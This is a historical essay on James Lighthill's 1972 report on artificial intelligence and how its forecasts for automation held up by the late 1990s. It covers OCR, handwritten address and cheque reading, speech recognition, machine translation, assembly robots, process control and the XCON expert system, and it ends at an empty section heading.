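# The Lighthill report's forecast for Advanced Automation, and how it turned out by the late 1990s

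## Lighthill's 1972 forecast and the researchers who disagreed

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence research that the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote in July 1972 for the Science Research Council, then the main funder of science in British universities. The Council published it early in 1973 with replies by four other scientists. It is best known for its harsh judgement of research into robots and general problem solving. According to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online edition of the whole volume, that judgement led the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill also looked ahead 25 years, to about 1997, and was more hopeful about one part of the field, which he called Advanced Automation. It covered machines that read, recognise speech, translate, assemble products, prove theorems and interpret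 scientific data.

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. He had made his name in fluid dynamics and had studied how fish swim and birds fly, according to WeAreSTS's *Should research into artificial intelligence be stopped?* He had never worked in AI. Applications for AI grants were growing, and the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, chose him because he wanted the opinion of an outsider with broad experience of interdisciplinary research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) called his report a "highly personal view", reached after two months of reading and of talking and writing to researchers.

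That view may not have been fully independent. The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers and concluded in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and mentions the Council's worries about cost. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. According to one obituary Agar cites, Lighthill held back his 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for the people who designed aircraft engines. Lighthill may have been right that AI did best close to its applications, but he was applying a general belief about science that he held before he spent 39 working days on the survey.

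### The three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, Advanced Automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific industrial, military, mathematical or scientific purposes. It went beyond existing industrial automation by using the computer's capacity for logic as well as arithmetic, but Lighthill wanted the same criteria to apply to both kinds of automation. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, which researchers built to serve psychology and neurobiology.

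Category B lay between the two, and the B stood for both "bridge" and "Building Robots". A robot in this sense could be a physical machine with a camera and an arm, or a program that played chess or moved blocks around a simulated table. It belonged in Category B because it mimicked some human ability without doing a useful job. Lighthill thought only contributions to the other two categories could justify such work.

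The boundary between the categories was unclear. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that a chess program fell into Category B and a parcel-packing robot into Category A, although a researcher might study both for the same reasons. Yet Agar noticed that Michie had himself drawn a similar map of computing research in the mid-1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the resemblance is too close to be chance, and that Lighthill must have taken his picture, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

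### Why Lighthill distrusted general methods

Lighthill judged Category A by whether AI could do better than conventional methods, meaning ordinary control engineering and data processing, which industry had used to automate a great deal over the same 25 years. For instance, landing a large aircraft takes intricate human skill, but Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that performed better than human pilots. The Air Registration Board had certified it after asking for convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. Another British firm, Image Analysing Computers, used conventional programming in the equipment it sold for measuring metal grains and blood cells in microscope images without human help.

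AI researchers accepted all this, but they hoped to add a general method that would work in many fields with little change. Lighthill thought that experience had not borne out this hope, and as a mathematician he singled out one cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger.

Suppose a program must find the right sequence of 12 steps, with 10 choices at each step. There are a trillion (10¹²) possible sequences. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *nʳ* sequences. A machine that checks a million sequences every second needs about eleven and a half days to check them all. Adding a thirteenth step increases that to nearly four months, so a computer ten times as fast can handle only one more step in the same time. Lighthill made this point about theorem proving, where he said the combinatorial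 explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster machines.

He was also thinking of programs that have to combine stored facts. If a program must consider every possible group of five facts, it has about 75 million groups to consider when it stores 100 facts and about 2.5 billion when it stores 200. Doubling the number of facts makes the work more than thirty times larger, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a machine that stores a lot of knowledge and organises it on its own.

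A program can avoid this problem by skipping most of the possibilities. If a rule of thumb cuts the 10 choices at each step to the best 3, then 12 steps give only 531,441 sequences, and the same machine finishes in about half a second. AI researchers called such rules heuristics. But in the programs Lighthill looked at, the rules came from people who knew the subject. He concluded that Advanced Automation succeeded only when programmers built in a large amount of domain knowledge, meaning detailed facts about the one field where the program would work.

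Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a program for chemists. A mass spectrometer breaks up a substance and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL used that record and the substance's empirical formula to list molecular structures that fitted both, with the most plausible first. Lighthill attributed its relatively good results to very careful study of how chemical structure affects mass spectra. He saw the same pattern in data retrieval, where systems for precisely defined types of data did quite well but general ones disappointed.

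### Verdicts on 1972 and predictions for 1997

Several of Lighthill's harshest statements are judgments of the field as it stood in 1972, and it would be unfair to treat them as forecasts. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach" and that even printed and typewritten characters had proved surprisingly hard to recognise. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and he considered the money spent on machines to recognise ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Programs that learned from many speakers looked feasible to him only for something like the ten digits. On translation, he agreed with a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which had found that enormous sums had produced very little of use.

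Translation is a mixed case. Lighthill added that programs seemed to handle language only when they stored very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion. He thought this was a bad sign for translation programs versatile enough to sell, but he put no date on that forecast. He did give a date when he reported that most researchers studying general problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect, before the end of the century, highly general systems that could learn or organise themselves while handling a large body of knowledge. This remark was about Category B, but it bears directly on whether general methods would ever help Category A.

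The forecast proper is in a short passage headed "The next twenty-five years", which Chilton Computing gives in full. Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. For Category A his predictions come to this:

1. Certain research areas would make "very substantial further progress".
2. Striking successes would not come in every area.
3. The work would become more and more specialised. Computer-aided design had already gone this way: general research dominated it early on, and then individual industries developed versions for their own problems.
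4. Techniques would advance fastest where researchers concentrated on practical problems, learned the technology and economics around them, and worked closely with control engineers.
5. Factory assembly might well be one of the most promising areas. The Japanese government had just announced a £40 million programme to automate it.
6. In mathematics, progress would come from watching much more closely how mathematicians actually prove theorems, and in scientific data handling from studying the peculiarities of each kind of data.
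7. AI would break up as a single field. Robots for practical tasks would join Category A, models of human thinking would join Category C, and continued failure in the rest of Category B would cost it prestige and eventually money.

"Steady but modest" is a later paraphrase of what Lighthill expected. His closest wording was the "definite (though not overwhelming) promise" of Categories A and C, and "very substantial" is much stronger than "modest". He gave no probabilities and proposed no measure of progress. He admitted that his view was broad, and thought that perhaps nothing more detailed was possible over 25 years.

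This makes some of the predictions very safe. Taken together, the first two can hardly fail, because Lighthill barely committed himself on which areas would do well, apart from factory assembly. The fourth has the most content, since it implies that areas closely tied to their field of application should have got further than areas that were not. But a technique that starts to work will attract engineers and customers, so a close link between research and application could be a result of success as easily as its cause.

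### The case for basic research

Nobody who replied to Lighthill objected to Advanced Automation as such. The argument was over where its ideas would come from.

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, relabelled Category B as basic research in AI, with the aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that Category A depended on it. People who work on automation have a duty to find the cheapest solution, which is often dull. An aircraft that follows a radio beam down to the runway, for example, needs no intelligence. Sutherland thought this pressure left people no time to develop general ideas or the programming languages that everyone later uses. He credited basic research with list processing (a way for programs to handle data whose size and shape nobody knows in advance) and with most of the other new concepts in the field.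 He also argued that applied problems involve too much specialist detail to make good teaching examples, so a country that funded only Category A would run short of people to do it.

Sutherland wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to deal with it. He agreed that a good heuristic applies to only one subject, but he thought the methods for combining heuristics were general. Nobody could yet know how well those methods would work on very large bodies of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's pessimism on this point almost an act of faith. That seems fair, since Lighthill had shown that blind search fails, and nobody was defending blind search.

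Michie replied with an analogy from Lighthill's own field, fluid flow. Laboratory robots, he wrote, are equipment for testing theories, as wind tunnels are in aeronautics. Aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight, and AI was looking for its equivalent, a general theory of intelligence. The analogy is good and cleverly chosen, but it is weakened by the fact, which Michie conceded, that the equivalent theory was still at a primitive stage. In 1972 a theory of intelligence was mostly a hope, whereas aerodynamics had long since proved useful to people who build aircraft.

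John McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, answered the landing example in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He agreed that no one would use AI to land an airliner at an airport, where radio signals fix its exact position and someone guarantees a straight, clear runway. But an aircraft landing on an unprepared dirt strip with no radio aids would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and watch for cows, potholes and mud. McCarthy thought conventional control engineering had nothing to offer there, and that driving a car in ordinary traffic would be harder still. Lighthill had picked a task that engineers had already made easy by controlling the surroundings, so his comparison is weak evidence about tasks where they can't.

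Lighthill was disappointed that people had to put so much detailed knowledge into their programs. McCarthy also argued that the hard part was finding a form in which a program could hold and use that knowledge, a problem that comes up in chemistry, chess and vision alike. If he was right, a success like DENDRAL is evidence for both sides, since it needed chemists and a way to write the chemistry down. McCarthy called AI's practical contributions up to then significant but mostly peripheral to its central ideas, and thought that even the work then under way on assembly with cameras might have come about without AI. He made an exception for DENDRAL, which he said had always had a specifically AI character. He also admitted that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had more than once published predictions that failed.

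Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. He wrote that the aim of Category A is technological, so any method will do if it works and doesn't cost too much. He also disputed Sutherland's history. He said that backtracking, in which a program that hits a dead end returns to an earlier point and tries something else, was a very old programming technique. He also said that people working on machine translation had known for at least sixteen years that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning. Needham named one general principle for using heuristics, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searching for the shortest path using estimates of the distance remaining, but he doubted that there were many more to find.

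Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who ran a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology and thought the subject's real value lay in explaining human thought. But he had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of Category B, because proving a theorem, following a conversation at a noisy party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to him to require the same skill of applying wide knowledge quickly. Lighthill had listed similar tasks under Category A: theorem proving, speech recognition and handwriting recognition.

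### The dates that AI researchers gave

Lighthill wrote partly in reaction to wild predictions. Some respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s. Opinion in the field was more mixed. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of old AI forecasts, describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

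An expert survey offers a better comparison for the more limited products of Category A. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, listed imaginary AI products and asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the whole group's answers and may then revise their own. The researchers described the results for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974), where they reported that 41 experts took part. Four of the products correspond closely to Lighthill's subjects.

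| Product | What was possible in 1974 | Expected prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Telling apart 50 to 100 categories; more was difficult | Late 1970s |
| Industrial robot that inspects and assembles by sight and touch | Preprogrammed tasks without feedback, such as spot welding | About 1980 |
| Order taker that answers spoken questions | A catalogue of about 500 items | About 1980 |
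| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, as accurately as a human typist | 50 to 100 arbitrary words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |

All four dates fall well within Lighthill's 25 years. Lighthill and the experts disagreed most about speech. He had just described the money spent on recognising ordinary speech as wasted, while they expected a working dictation machine in little more than a decade. Their views on factory robots were much closer, though only the experts named a year.

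The dates are for prototypes, which can come long before anything a factory or an office would buy. Firschein and his co-authors also acknowledged problems with their method. The three rounds of questions took about five hours of an expert's time, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, and the ratings bunched around "moderately expert" because real experts rated themselves too low and novices too high. This gave the novices' guesses too much weight. The researchers tried to calibrate for this but knew of no valid way to remove the problem.

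## How well machines could read, transcribe speech and translate by the late 1990s

### Printed text

Lighthill wrote in 1972 that machines had made good progress with printed and typewritten characters, although the job had proved surprisingly hard. By the mid-1990s anyone with a personal computer and a scanner could buy an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which turns a picture of a page into searchable, editable text. Such a program typically splits the page into lines and the lines into characters, compares each shape with what it has learned from many typefaces, and uses a dictionary to settle doubtful cases.

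The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the leading OCR programs every year from 1992. Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, ran programs from eight organisations on more than 1,500 pages of business letters, scientific documents, magazines and newspapers. Four typists independently typed every passage to establish the correct text. The researchers also marked by hand which parts of each page the programs should read, leaving out equations, advertisements and anything a person couldn't make out. This made the test somewhat easier than office work.

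They counted an error for each character that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace. If a program reads "modern" as "modem", the editor must change the last *m* to an *r* and add an *n*, which makes two errors. The score is then

character accuracy = (number of characters − number of errors) / number of characters

A score of 99% sounds excellent, but it means 20 errors on a page of 2,000 characters, or about two in every three lines.

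In 1995 the leading programs fell short of that on difficult material. Nartker (1995), in *Quarterly Progress Report*, gives results for five of them on 785 pages picked at random from a US Department of Energy collection of scientific and technical documents. They got between 96.06% and 97.81% of the characters right, so even the best made about 41 errors a page. When the researchers combined all five by majority vote, the score rose to 98.24%, or about 33 errors a page.

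About 75% of the errors fell on the worst 20% of the pages, which had broken or touching letters, difficult tables, or lines that curved because the page had been photocopied from a bound book. If the best program's errors were distributed the same way, it made about 13 errors a page on the better 80% of pages, an accuracy of a little over 99%, and about 150 a page on the rest.

A smaller American test found the same pattern two years later. Garris, Janet and Klein (1997), in *Impact of Image Quality on Machine Print Optical Character Recognition*, tried three commercial programs on 15 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of regulations and notices. They sorted the pages by eye into good, bad and ugly. All three programs got about 0.5% to 2% of the characters wrong on the good pages, and two of them got 2% to 5% wrong on the bad pages. On the ugly pages the error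 rate reached as high as 74% and depended heavily on the type of damage. Where ink had bled through the paper, the best program stayed below 10%, but where the press had smudged the letters so that they looked typed twice, no program got below 40%.

OCR could still save a lot of work. A clerk needed 50 minutes to type one of these dense pages, while the two programs that ran on personal computers took 35 to 40 seconds. Somebody then had to find the 60 or so mistakes that a 1% error rate leaves in 6,000 characters. The programs flagged doubtful characters to help with this, and Rice and colleagues found that an editor could correct 20% to 45% of the errors by looking at only 0.5% of the text. The technology was also improving fast. On magazine pages that the Nevada team had used the year before, two of the best programs made 27% to 28% fewer errors than their previous versions, although a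 third made 6% more.

### Handwritten addresses

Lighthill had called reading handwriting completely out of reach. Martin Lam, a former British civil servant, reviewed the report's judgements in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) and thought this one had mostly held up. He made an exception for checking signatures, mentioned Japanese systems that could read clearly written characters, and suggested that postal codes might come next.

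By the late 1990s, a computer program could read handwritten addresses on letters. It came from research at the University at Buffalo that the US Postal Service had funded since the early 1980s. The university's *U.S. Postal Service Honors Cedar Staff Members* (1998) puts the total funding at $35 million over 15 years. The program finds the block of writing that contains the address, then looks for the city, state, street and ZIP code (the American postal code) until it can assign an eleven-digit code to the letter. According to Down To Earth's *Smart decoder* (1997), it deciphers the ZIP code first, looks up the street names in that area, and matches them against the handwriting.

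The list of streets makes the problem far smaller. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, but if a ZIP code covers 200 streets, the program has only 200 candidates. If it can also read the house number, it can rule out every street without that number. The program can recognize "Madison" without making out each letter, because it only has to find that the scrawl looks more like "Madison" than like any other name left on the list.

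In April 1997 the Postal Service's handwriting recognition system was a pilot at 34 sites and could read up to 20% of handwritten addresses. The Postal Service launched it more widely just before Christmas that year. Saldarini (1999) reports in *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* that it routed about 400 million pieces of mail during the 1998 Christmas season and saved at least $90 million in its first year. These figures come from the head of marketing at one of the companies that tuned the software, so they may be too high.

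She also said that the system was accurate 30% to 40% of the time with handwritten addresses. She almost certainly meant that it could finish that share of the addresses and left the others to clerks, since no postal service would keep a machine that sent most letters to the wrong place. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, distinguish the encode rate, which is the share of mail to which the machine assigns a code, from the error rate, which is how often that code is wrong. They planned to measure both on a million handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites with the equipment. People would work out the right answer by hand for 100,000 of the images. Some digits were so ambiguous that two people could disagree, in which case a third would decide.

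Saldarini gives no error rate, but the Postal Service's plans suggest that the machines worked well enough. It had set up remote encoding centres as a temporary measure, where clerks typed in addresses that the sorting machines couldn't read. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) reports that the latest improvements would let the Postal Service close nine of the centres.

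### Bank cheques and convolutional networks

Banks also had a large pile of paper with a narrow range of things written on it. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. It recognised characters with a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples what each character looks like. For handwritten digits it works roughly like this:

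1. The program receives an image of a digit as a grid of numbers, one for the darkness of each point.
2. A small detector, five points wide and five high, slides across the grid. At each position it multiplies the 25 numbers under it by 25 adjustable weights and adds up the results. With suitable weights the sum is large wherever there is, say, a vertical stroke. The first layer has six such detectors, each of which produces its own map of where it found its pattern.
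3. The next layer averages neighbouring values in each map, so that it matters less if the writer put a stroke slightly to one side.
4. Further layers combine these maps in the same way to detect larger patterns, and the last layer gives a score to each digit from 0 to 9.
5. In training, the weights start out random. The program looks at an image that a person has labelled as a 7, calculates how far its scores are from the right answer, and works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next image.

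Each detector uses the same weights everywhere on the image, so the first layer has only 156 numbers to learn (six detectors with 25 weights and one constant each). A detector that has learned a stroke in one corner can also recognise it anywhere else. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, the network misread fewer than 1% of 10,000 new ones.

A cheque is harder to read than a single digit because each extra digit adds another chance of error. At 99% accuracy per digit, a program gets all five digits of an amount right only about 95% of the time. Digits also touch each other, so it can be unclear where one stops and the next begins. LeCun's system kept several ways of dividing the amount into characters, scored the characters in each, and chose the best overall reading that was also a valid sum of money. It could reject a reading with three digits after the decimal point, for example.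 The researchers trained the parts of the system together, so that the network learned to reduce errors in the final amount, not just in single characters.

As in mail sorting, the system could reject an item instead of guessing. On a test set of business cheques with machine-printed amounts, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and passed the remaining 17% to people. A bank can save money with such a system even while it still needs clerks.

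### Speech

When Lighthill described the money spent on recognising ordinary speech as wasted, the US Defense Department's research agency had just started spending more on it. Its programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed to build a machine that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, but it used a stored network of all the sentences a user was allowed to say, which were requests about a collection of documents. The agency did not fund a follow-up and returned to speech only in the 1980s.

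The method that eventually worked was already around. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM were both using hidden Markov models in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the 1980s most speech researchers had adopted them. The idea is to treat recognition as a question of probability. Of all the possible sequences of words, the program looks for the one that is most probable given the sound, and by Bayes' rule

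P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right comes from the hidden Markov model. It represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, such as its beginning, middle and end, and joins these chains into words. About a hundred times a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it can fit slow and fast speakers. Each state has its own probabilities of producing different mixtures of frequencies. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and has to infer them. All these probabilities come from many hours of transcribed recordings of speech.

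The second factor comes from a language model. In the 1990s this was usually a table of how often each word followed the two words before it in millions of words of text. Suppose someone says "a bowl of ice cream", and the sound happens to fit "I scream" slightly better, with a probability of 0.006 against 0.004. If the language model gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.001 after "a bowl of" and "I scream" one of 0.000001, the products are 0.000004 and 0.000000006. "Ice cream" wins by a factor of more than 600. (The numbers are invented, but real systems settled such cases in this way.)

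Speech recognition also faces a combinatorial explosion. With 100 states and 100 time steps, about a second of speech, a model that can move between any two states has 10²⁰⁰ possible paths. But at each step the program needs to keep only the best path into each state, because a worse path into the same state can never become the better one later. This takes about a million comparisons (100 × 100 × 100). Large vocabularies still required further shortcuts, but this shortcut is exact and needs no rule of thumb from a human expert.

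Researchers measure speech transcription by word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says "send the report to the Paris office today" and the program writes "send a report to Paris office to day". It has replaced the first "the" with "a", dropped the second, and split "today" into two words, which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes four errors in eight words, or 50%, though most people would understand the message.

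The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran official tests in which laboratories processed the same recordings. By the mid-1990s the best systems had a word error rate of about 7% on people reading business news aloud into a good microphone. On telephone conversations between strangers the rate was around 40%, which made the transcripts close to unusable. In 1997 Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such results with those of human listeners, who got about 1% of the words wrong in the news and about 4% in the conversations. The conversations were harder for both people and machines because speakers mumbled, interrupted themselves and left sentences unfinished, and the telephone line removed part of the sound.

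Commercial products were limited to the easier conditions. In 1990 Lam found no system for continuous speech on the market, only prototypes that took measured dictation with a reported vocabulary of 2,000 words. In 1997 Dragon Systems, the company Baker had co-founded, released NaturallySpeaking, and IBM followed with ViaVoice a few months later. Both ran on an ordinary personal computer and let people dictate on almost any subject without pausing between words. Users wore a headset and first read aloud for a while so that the program could adapt to their voice. Even at 95% accuracy, a 300-word letter would need 15 corrections.

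Telephone services had to work for any caller, even on a bad line, so they recognised only a limited set of words and names. From 1992 the American telephone company AT&T used speech recognition to handle operator-assisted calls, with a vocabulary of five phrases such as "collect" and "calling card". The system could pick out these phrases even when the caller added other words, and it handled more than a billion calls a year. By the later 1990s, customers of the stockbroker Charles Schwab could ask an automated line for share prices by company name, from a list of thousands.

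### Translation

Lighthill considered translation the field's most notorious disappointment. He expected that programs would need very detailed knowledge of their subject, and he doubted that any would be versatile enough to sell. The Canadian system Météo fits the first of these predictions very well. Researchers at the University of Montreal built it to translate public weather bulletins from English into French, and it went into daily use in 1977. Bulletins have a small vocabulary and a clipped, repetitive grammar, and a word like "heavy" nearly always describes rain or snow, so the program rarely had to choose between meanings. By the 1990s it was translating tens of thousands of words a day, and human translators had to change only a few percent of its output. The same group also tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals, whose sentences are longer and more varied, but that project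 ended in 1981 without producing a system worth its cost.

Systran was used on much broader material. It combined large bilingual dictionaries with hand-written rules for analysing a sentence and rearranging it in the other language. The US Air Force had used it for Russian since 1970, and the European Commission acquired it in 1976. Lam, who had worked at the Commission, judged that it conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, and that its style was not always worse than the original's. But it made mistakes that no human translator would make. It once translated "satellite channel" for him as "Manche de satellite", because *la Manche* is the French name for the English Channel. Editors had to correct such errors and make the text idiomatic, which Lam thought could be harder when a translation was accurate but slightly unnatural throughout. He estimated that about 10% of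 the output from Japanese systems needed editing, and buyers apparently still saved time and money.

Many people could use machine translations without having them edited. By the late 1990s Commission staff were running hundreds of thousands of pages a year through Systran, often to find out what a document was about or to get a rough draft. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista put Systran on the web as Babel Fish, a free service that translated between English and five other European languages. Within months it was handling about half a million requests a day. This traffic is little evidence of quality, since some users were entering jokes and proverbs to see what came back, but it does show that a poor translation, free and available in seconds, was useful to people who would never have hired a translator.

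### Which of the 1972 verdicts still held in 1998

By 1998 Lighthill had been proved wrong about handwriting, at least for addresses, and about whether anyone would buy a general translation program. He was most clearly wrong to doubt that programs could learn from many speakers to recognise more than a handful of words. The systems in the official tests of the mid-1990s learned from hundreds of speakers and recognised tens of thousands of words, including words spoken by people who were not in the training data.

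Lighthill's pessimism proved much more accurate for unrestricted material. In 1998, no machine could reliably read a stranger's handwritten letter, which, unlike an address, can't be matched against a list of streets. Ordinary telephone conversations were still too hard for machines to transcribe, and machine translations needed a human editor before publication.

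## Automation in factories, laboratories and mathematics by the late 1990s

### Assembly robots

Lighthill was most hopeful about factory assembly, and he pointed to a £40 million Japanese programme. He didn't name it, so it is hard to be sure what became of it. It may have been the trade ministry's plan for an unmanned factory, which seems to have shrunk during the 1970s into a programme on flexible manufacturing with lasers. In any case, Japanese industry went on to install far more assembly robots than industry in any other country.

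About 720,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide at the end of 1998, according to estimates by the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics, reported in *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000). Japan had just over 410,000, or 57%. Assembly was the largest use there, with 40% of the country's robots in figures from about 1993 quoted in The Fountain's *Industrial Robots*. If that share still held in 1998, Japan had about 165,000 assembly robots, nearly a quarter of all the robots in the world. Some of the machines counted as robots were probably quite simple, because countries differed in what they counted. A few countries even included automatic equipment for putting components on circuit boards.

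Assembly mattered much less in the United States. Around 1999, moving materials accounted for 32% of American robot purchases by value, welding for 33%, coating for 13% and cutting for 5%, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications*. That leaves at most 17% for assembly.

Lighthill had reported an argument that the spatial relationships in assembly were too complex for conventional control engineering and would need much more advanced software. Engineers mostly avoided this problem. Most assembly robots of the 1980s and 1990s worked without vision or touch sensing. A popular design was the SCARA arm, which Hiroshi Makino developed at the University of Yamanashi in the late 1970s. It is stiff vertically but gives a little sideways. If it pushes a pin down slightly off centre, the sloping edge of the hole guides the pin into place,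 so the robot doesn't have to detect the error. Manufacturers also redesigned their products so that every part could be inserted from above.

Lighthill was right about assembly, at least for small products made in large numbers, but the methods that succeeded combined conventional engineering with detailed knowledge of the product. In car factories, robots welded and painted the bodies. People still did nearly all of the final assembly, because parts such as wiring and carpets bend, and no change to a robot's wrist could compensate for that.

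### Cameras on the production line

*Guiding a Robot by Visual Feedback in Assembling Tasks* (Shirai and Inoue, 1973) described a robot at the Japanese government's Electrotechnical Laboratory that fitted a block into a box. The robot turned the camera image into a line drawing, calculated how far the block was out of position, moved it, and repeated these steps until the block was in. This was close to the general research on hand-eye coordination that Lighthill found so discouraging.

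Hitachi wanted a machine that could attach fine wires to transistors, but each chip lay in a slightly different position. Hitachi's program searched the camera image for small, distinctive patches of the chip's surface by comparing a stored picture of each patch with every part of the image. A scratch might resemble one patch, but two false matches were unlikely to be the right distance apart. Two correct matches also showed how far the chip had turned. One computer could run 50 assembly machines this way. According to Robogaku, a Japanese online archive of robotics research, the method soon became the industry standard for making semiconductors.

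Yachida and Tsuji (1980), in *Industrial Computer Vision in Japan*, wrote that Japanese computer vision research had concentrated on industrial uses and that several systems were already working in factories. Lighthill had recommended this kind of focus. The matching technique was fairly general, since an engineer could use it on a new product by storing new image patches, but it depended on a fixed camera, good lighting and a known part.

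By the late 1990s, machine vision systems could locate a part to within a fraction of a pixel, measure it, read its label and check that no component was missing. They still had trouble with bins of jumbled parts, which overlap, cast shadows on each other and can lie at any angle.

### Control of refineries and chemical plants

The most widespread success in industrial control came from conventional methods. Model predictive control is a way of running a plant by repeatedly planning a short distance ahead. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

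1. Engineers deliberately change a setting, such as a fuel valve, and record how the plant responds. They use these tests to build a mathematical model.
2. While the plant is running, the controller takes measurements and uses the model to predict what would happen under different series of future adjustments.
3. It chooses the series that keeps the predictions closest to the targets without breaking any limits, such as a maximum pressure.
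4. It makes only the first adjustment. At the next interval, often about a minute later, it measures again and makes a new plan, so errors in the model don't build up.

In one of the simplest models, the predicted output is a weighted sum of recent inputs:

*y*(*t*) = *h*₁*u*(*t* − 1) + *h*₂*u*(*t* − 2) + *h*₃*u*(*t* − 3) + …

Suppose that burning one extra unit of fuel for a minute makes a furnace 3 degrees hotter after one minute, 2 degrees hotter after two and 1 degree hotter after three. Burning one extra unit every minute then raises the temperature by 3 degrees after one minute, 5 after two and 6 after three. To reach 6 degrees within the first minute, the controller can burn two extra units and then cut back to two-thirds of an extra unit in the second minute. If the valve allows only 1.5 extra units, the controller plans to burn 1.5 and then 1, which gives 4.5 degrees after one minute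 and 6 after two.

Better control makes companies money because a plant is often most profitable right next to one of its limits. If a furnace must stay below 500 degrees and its temperature can drift 10 degrees from the target, the operators have to aim for 490. If better control cuts the drift to 3 degrees, they can aim for 497. One early application to a refinery distillation column earned a reported $150,000 a year by producing more of the lighter product.

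Qin and Badgwell asked the companies that sold these controllers how many they had installed. The total was more than 4,600 by the end of 1999, over twice as many as in their survey five years earlier. Of those that could be classified, 67% were in refining. Each vendor decided what to count as one application. Some applications had a single variable, while the largest managed 603 measurements by adjusting 283 settings. The total excludes controllers that operating companies built or installed themselves.

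Engineers at Shell first used their version of model predictive control in 1973, a year after Lighthill wrote his report. Academics had described the basic idea in the 1960s, but the control theory of the time generally ignored limits on valves and temperatures, and plant engineers either didn't know the theory or thought it impractical. The version that succeeded owed little to AI, but it was general in the sense that the same algorithm could run a refinery or a paper mill once engineers had tested how the plant responded.

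### Computer orders

Conventional programming failed at another industrial task. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing, and decide where each of the 90 or so components should go. Digital tried several times to write a conventional program to do this, but never succeeded.

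John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built R1, an expert system, which is a program that stores specialists' knowledge as a large set of rules. Digital later called it XCON. As McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), each rule lists some conditions and an action. For example, when the program is placing a certain kind of circuit board and has found a backplane with enough free slots, one rule has it check next whether there is panel space for the board. At every step the program applies a rule that fits the current state of the order. If two rules fit, it uses the more specific one.

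A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A program that tried every combination would have to check about 10⁴⁷⁷. XCON needed almost no search, because its rules contained enough knowledge to make an acceptable choice at each step, so it never had to go back. McDermott had expected to need rules for detecting and undoing mistakes, but they proved unnecessary.

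The first version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, most of them for special cases that specialists had noticed while reviewing its results. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using it regularly in January 1980. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that it eventually configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year, but doesn't break the figure down.

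XCON fits Lighthill's forecast very well, because domain knowledge succeeded where conventional programming had failed. But McDermott wrote its rules in OPS, a general-purpose language that came out of military-funded AI research. The rules also took a lot of work to maintain. By the late 1980s there were more than 10,000 of them, and Digital had to change a large share every year to handle new products.

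### Cervical smears

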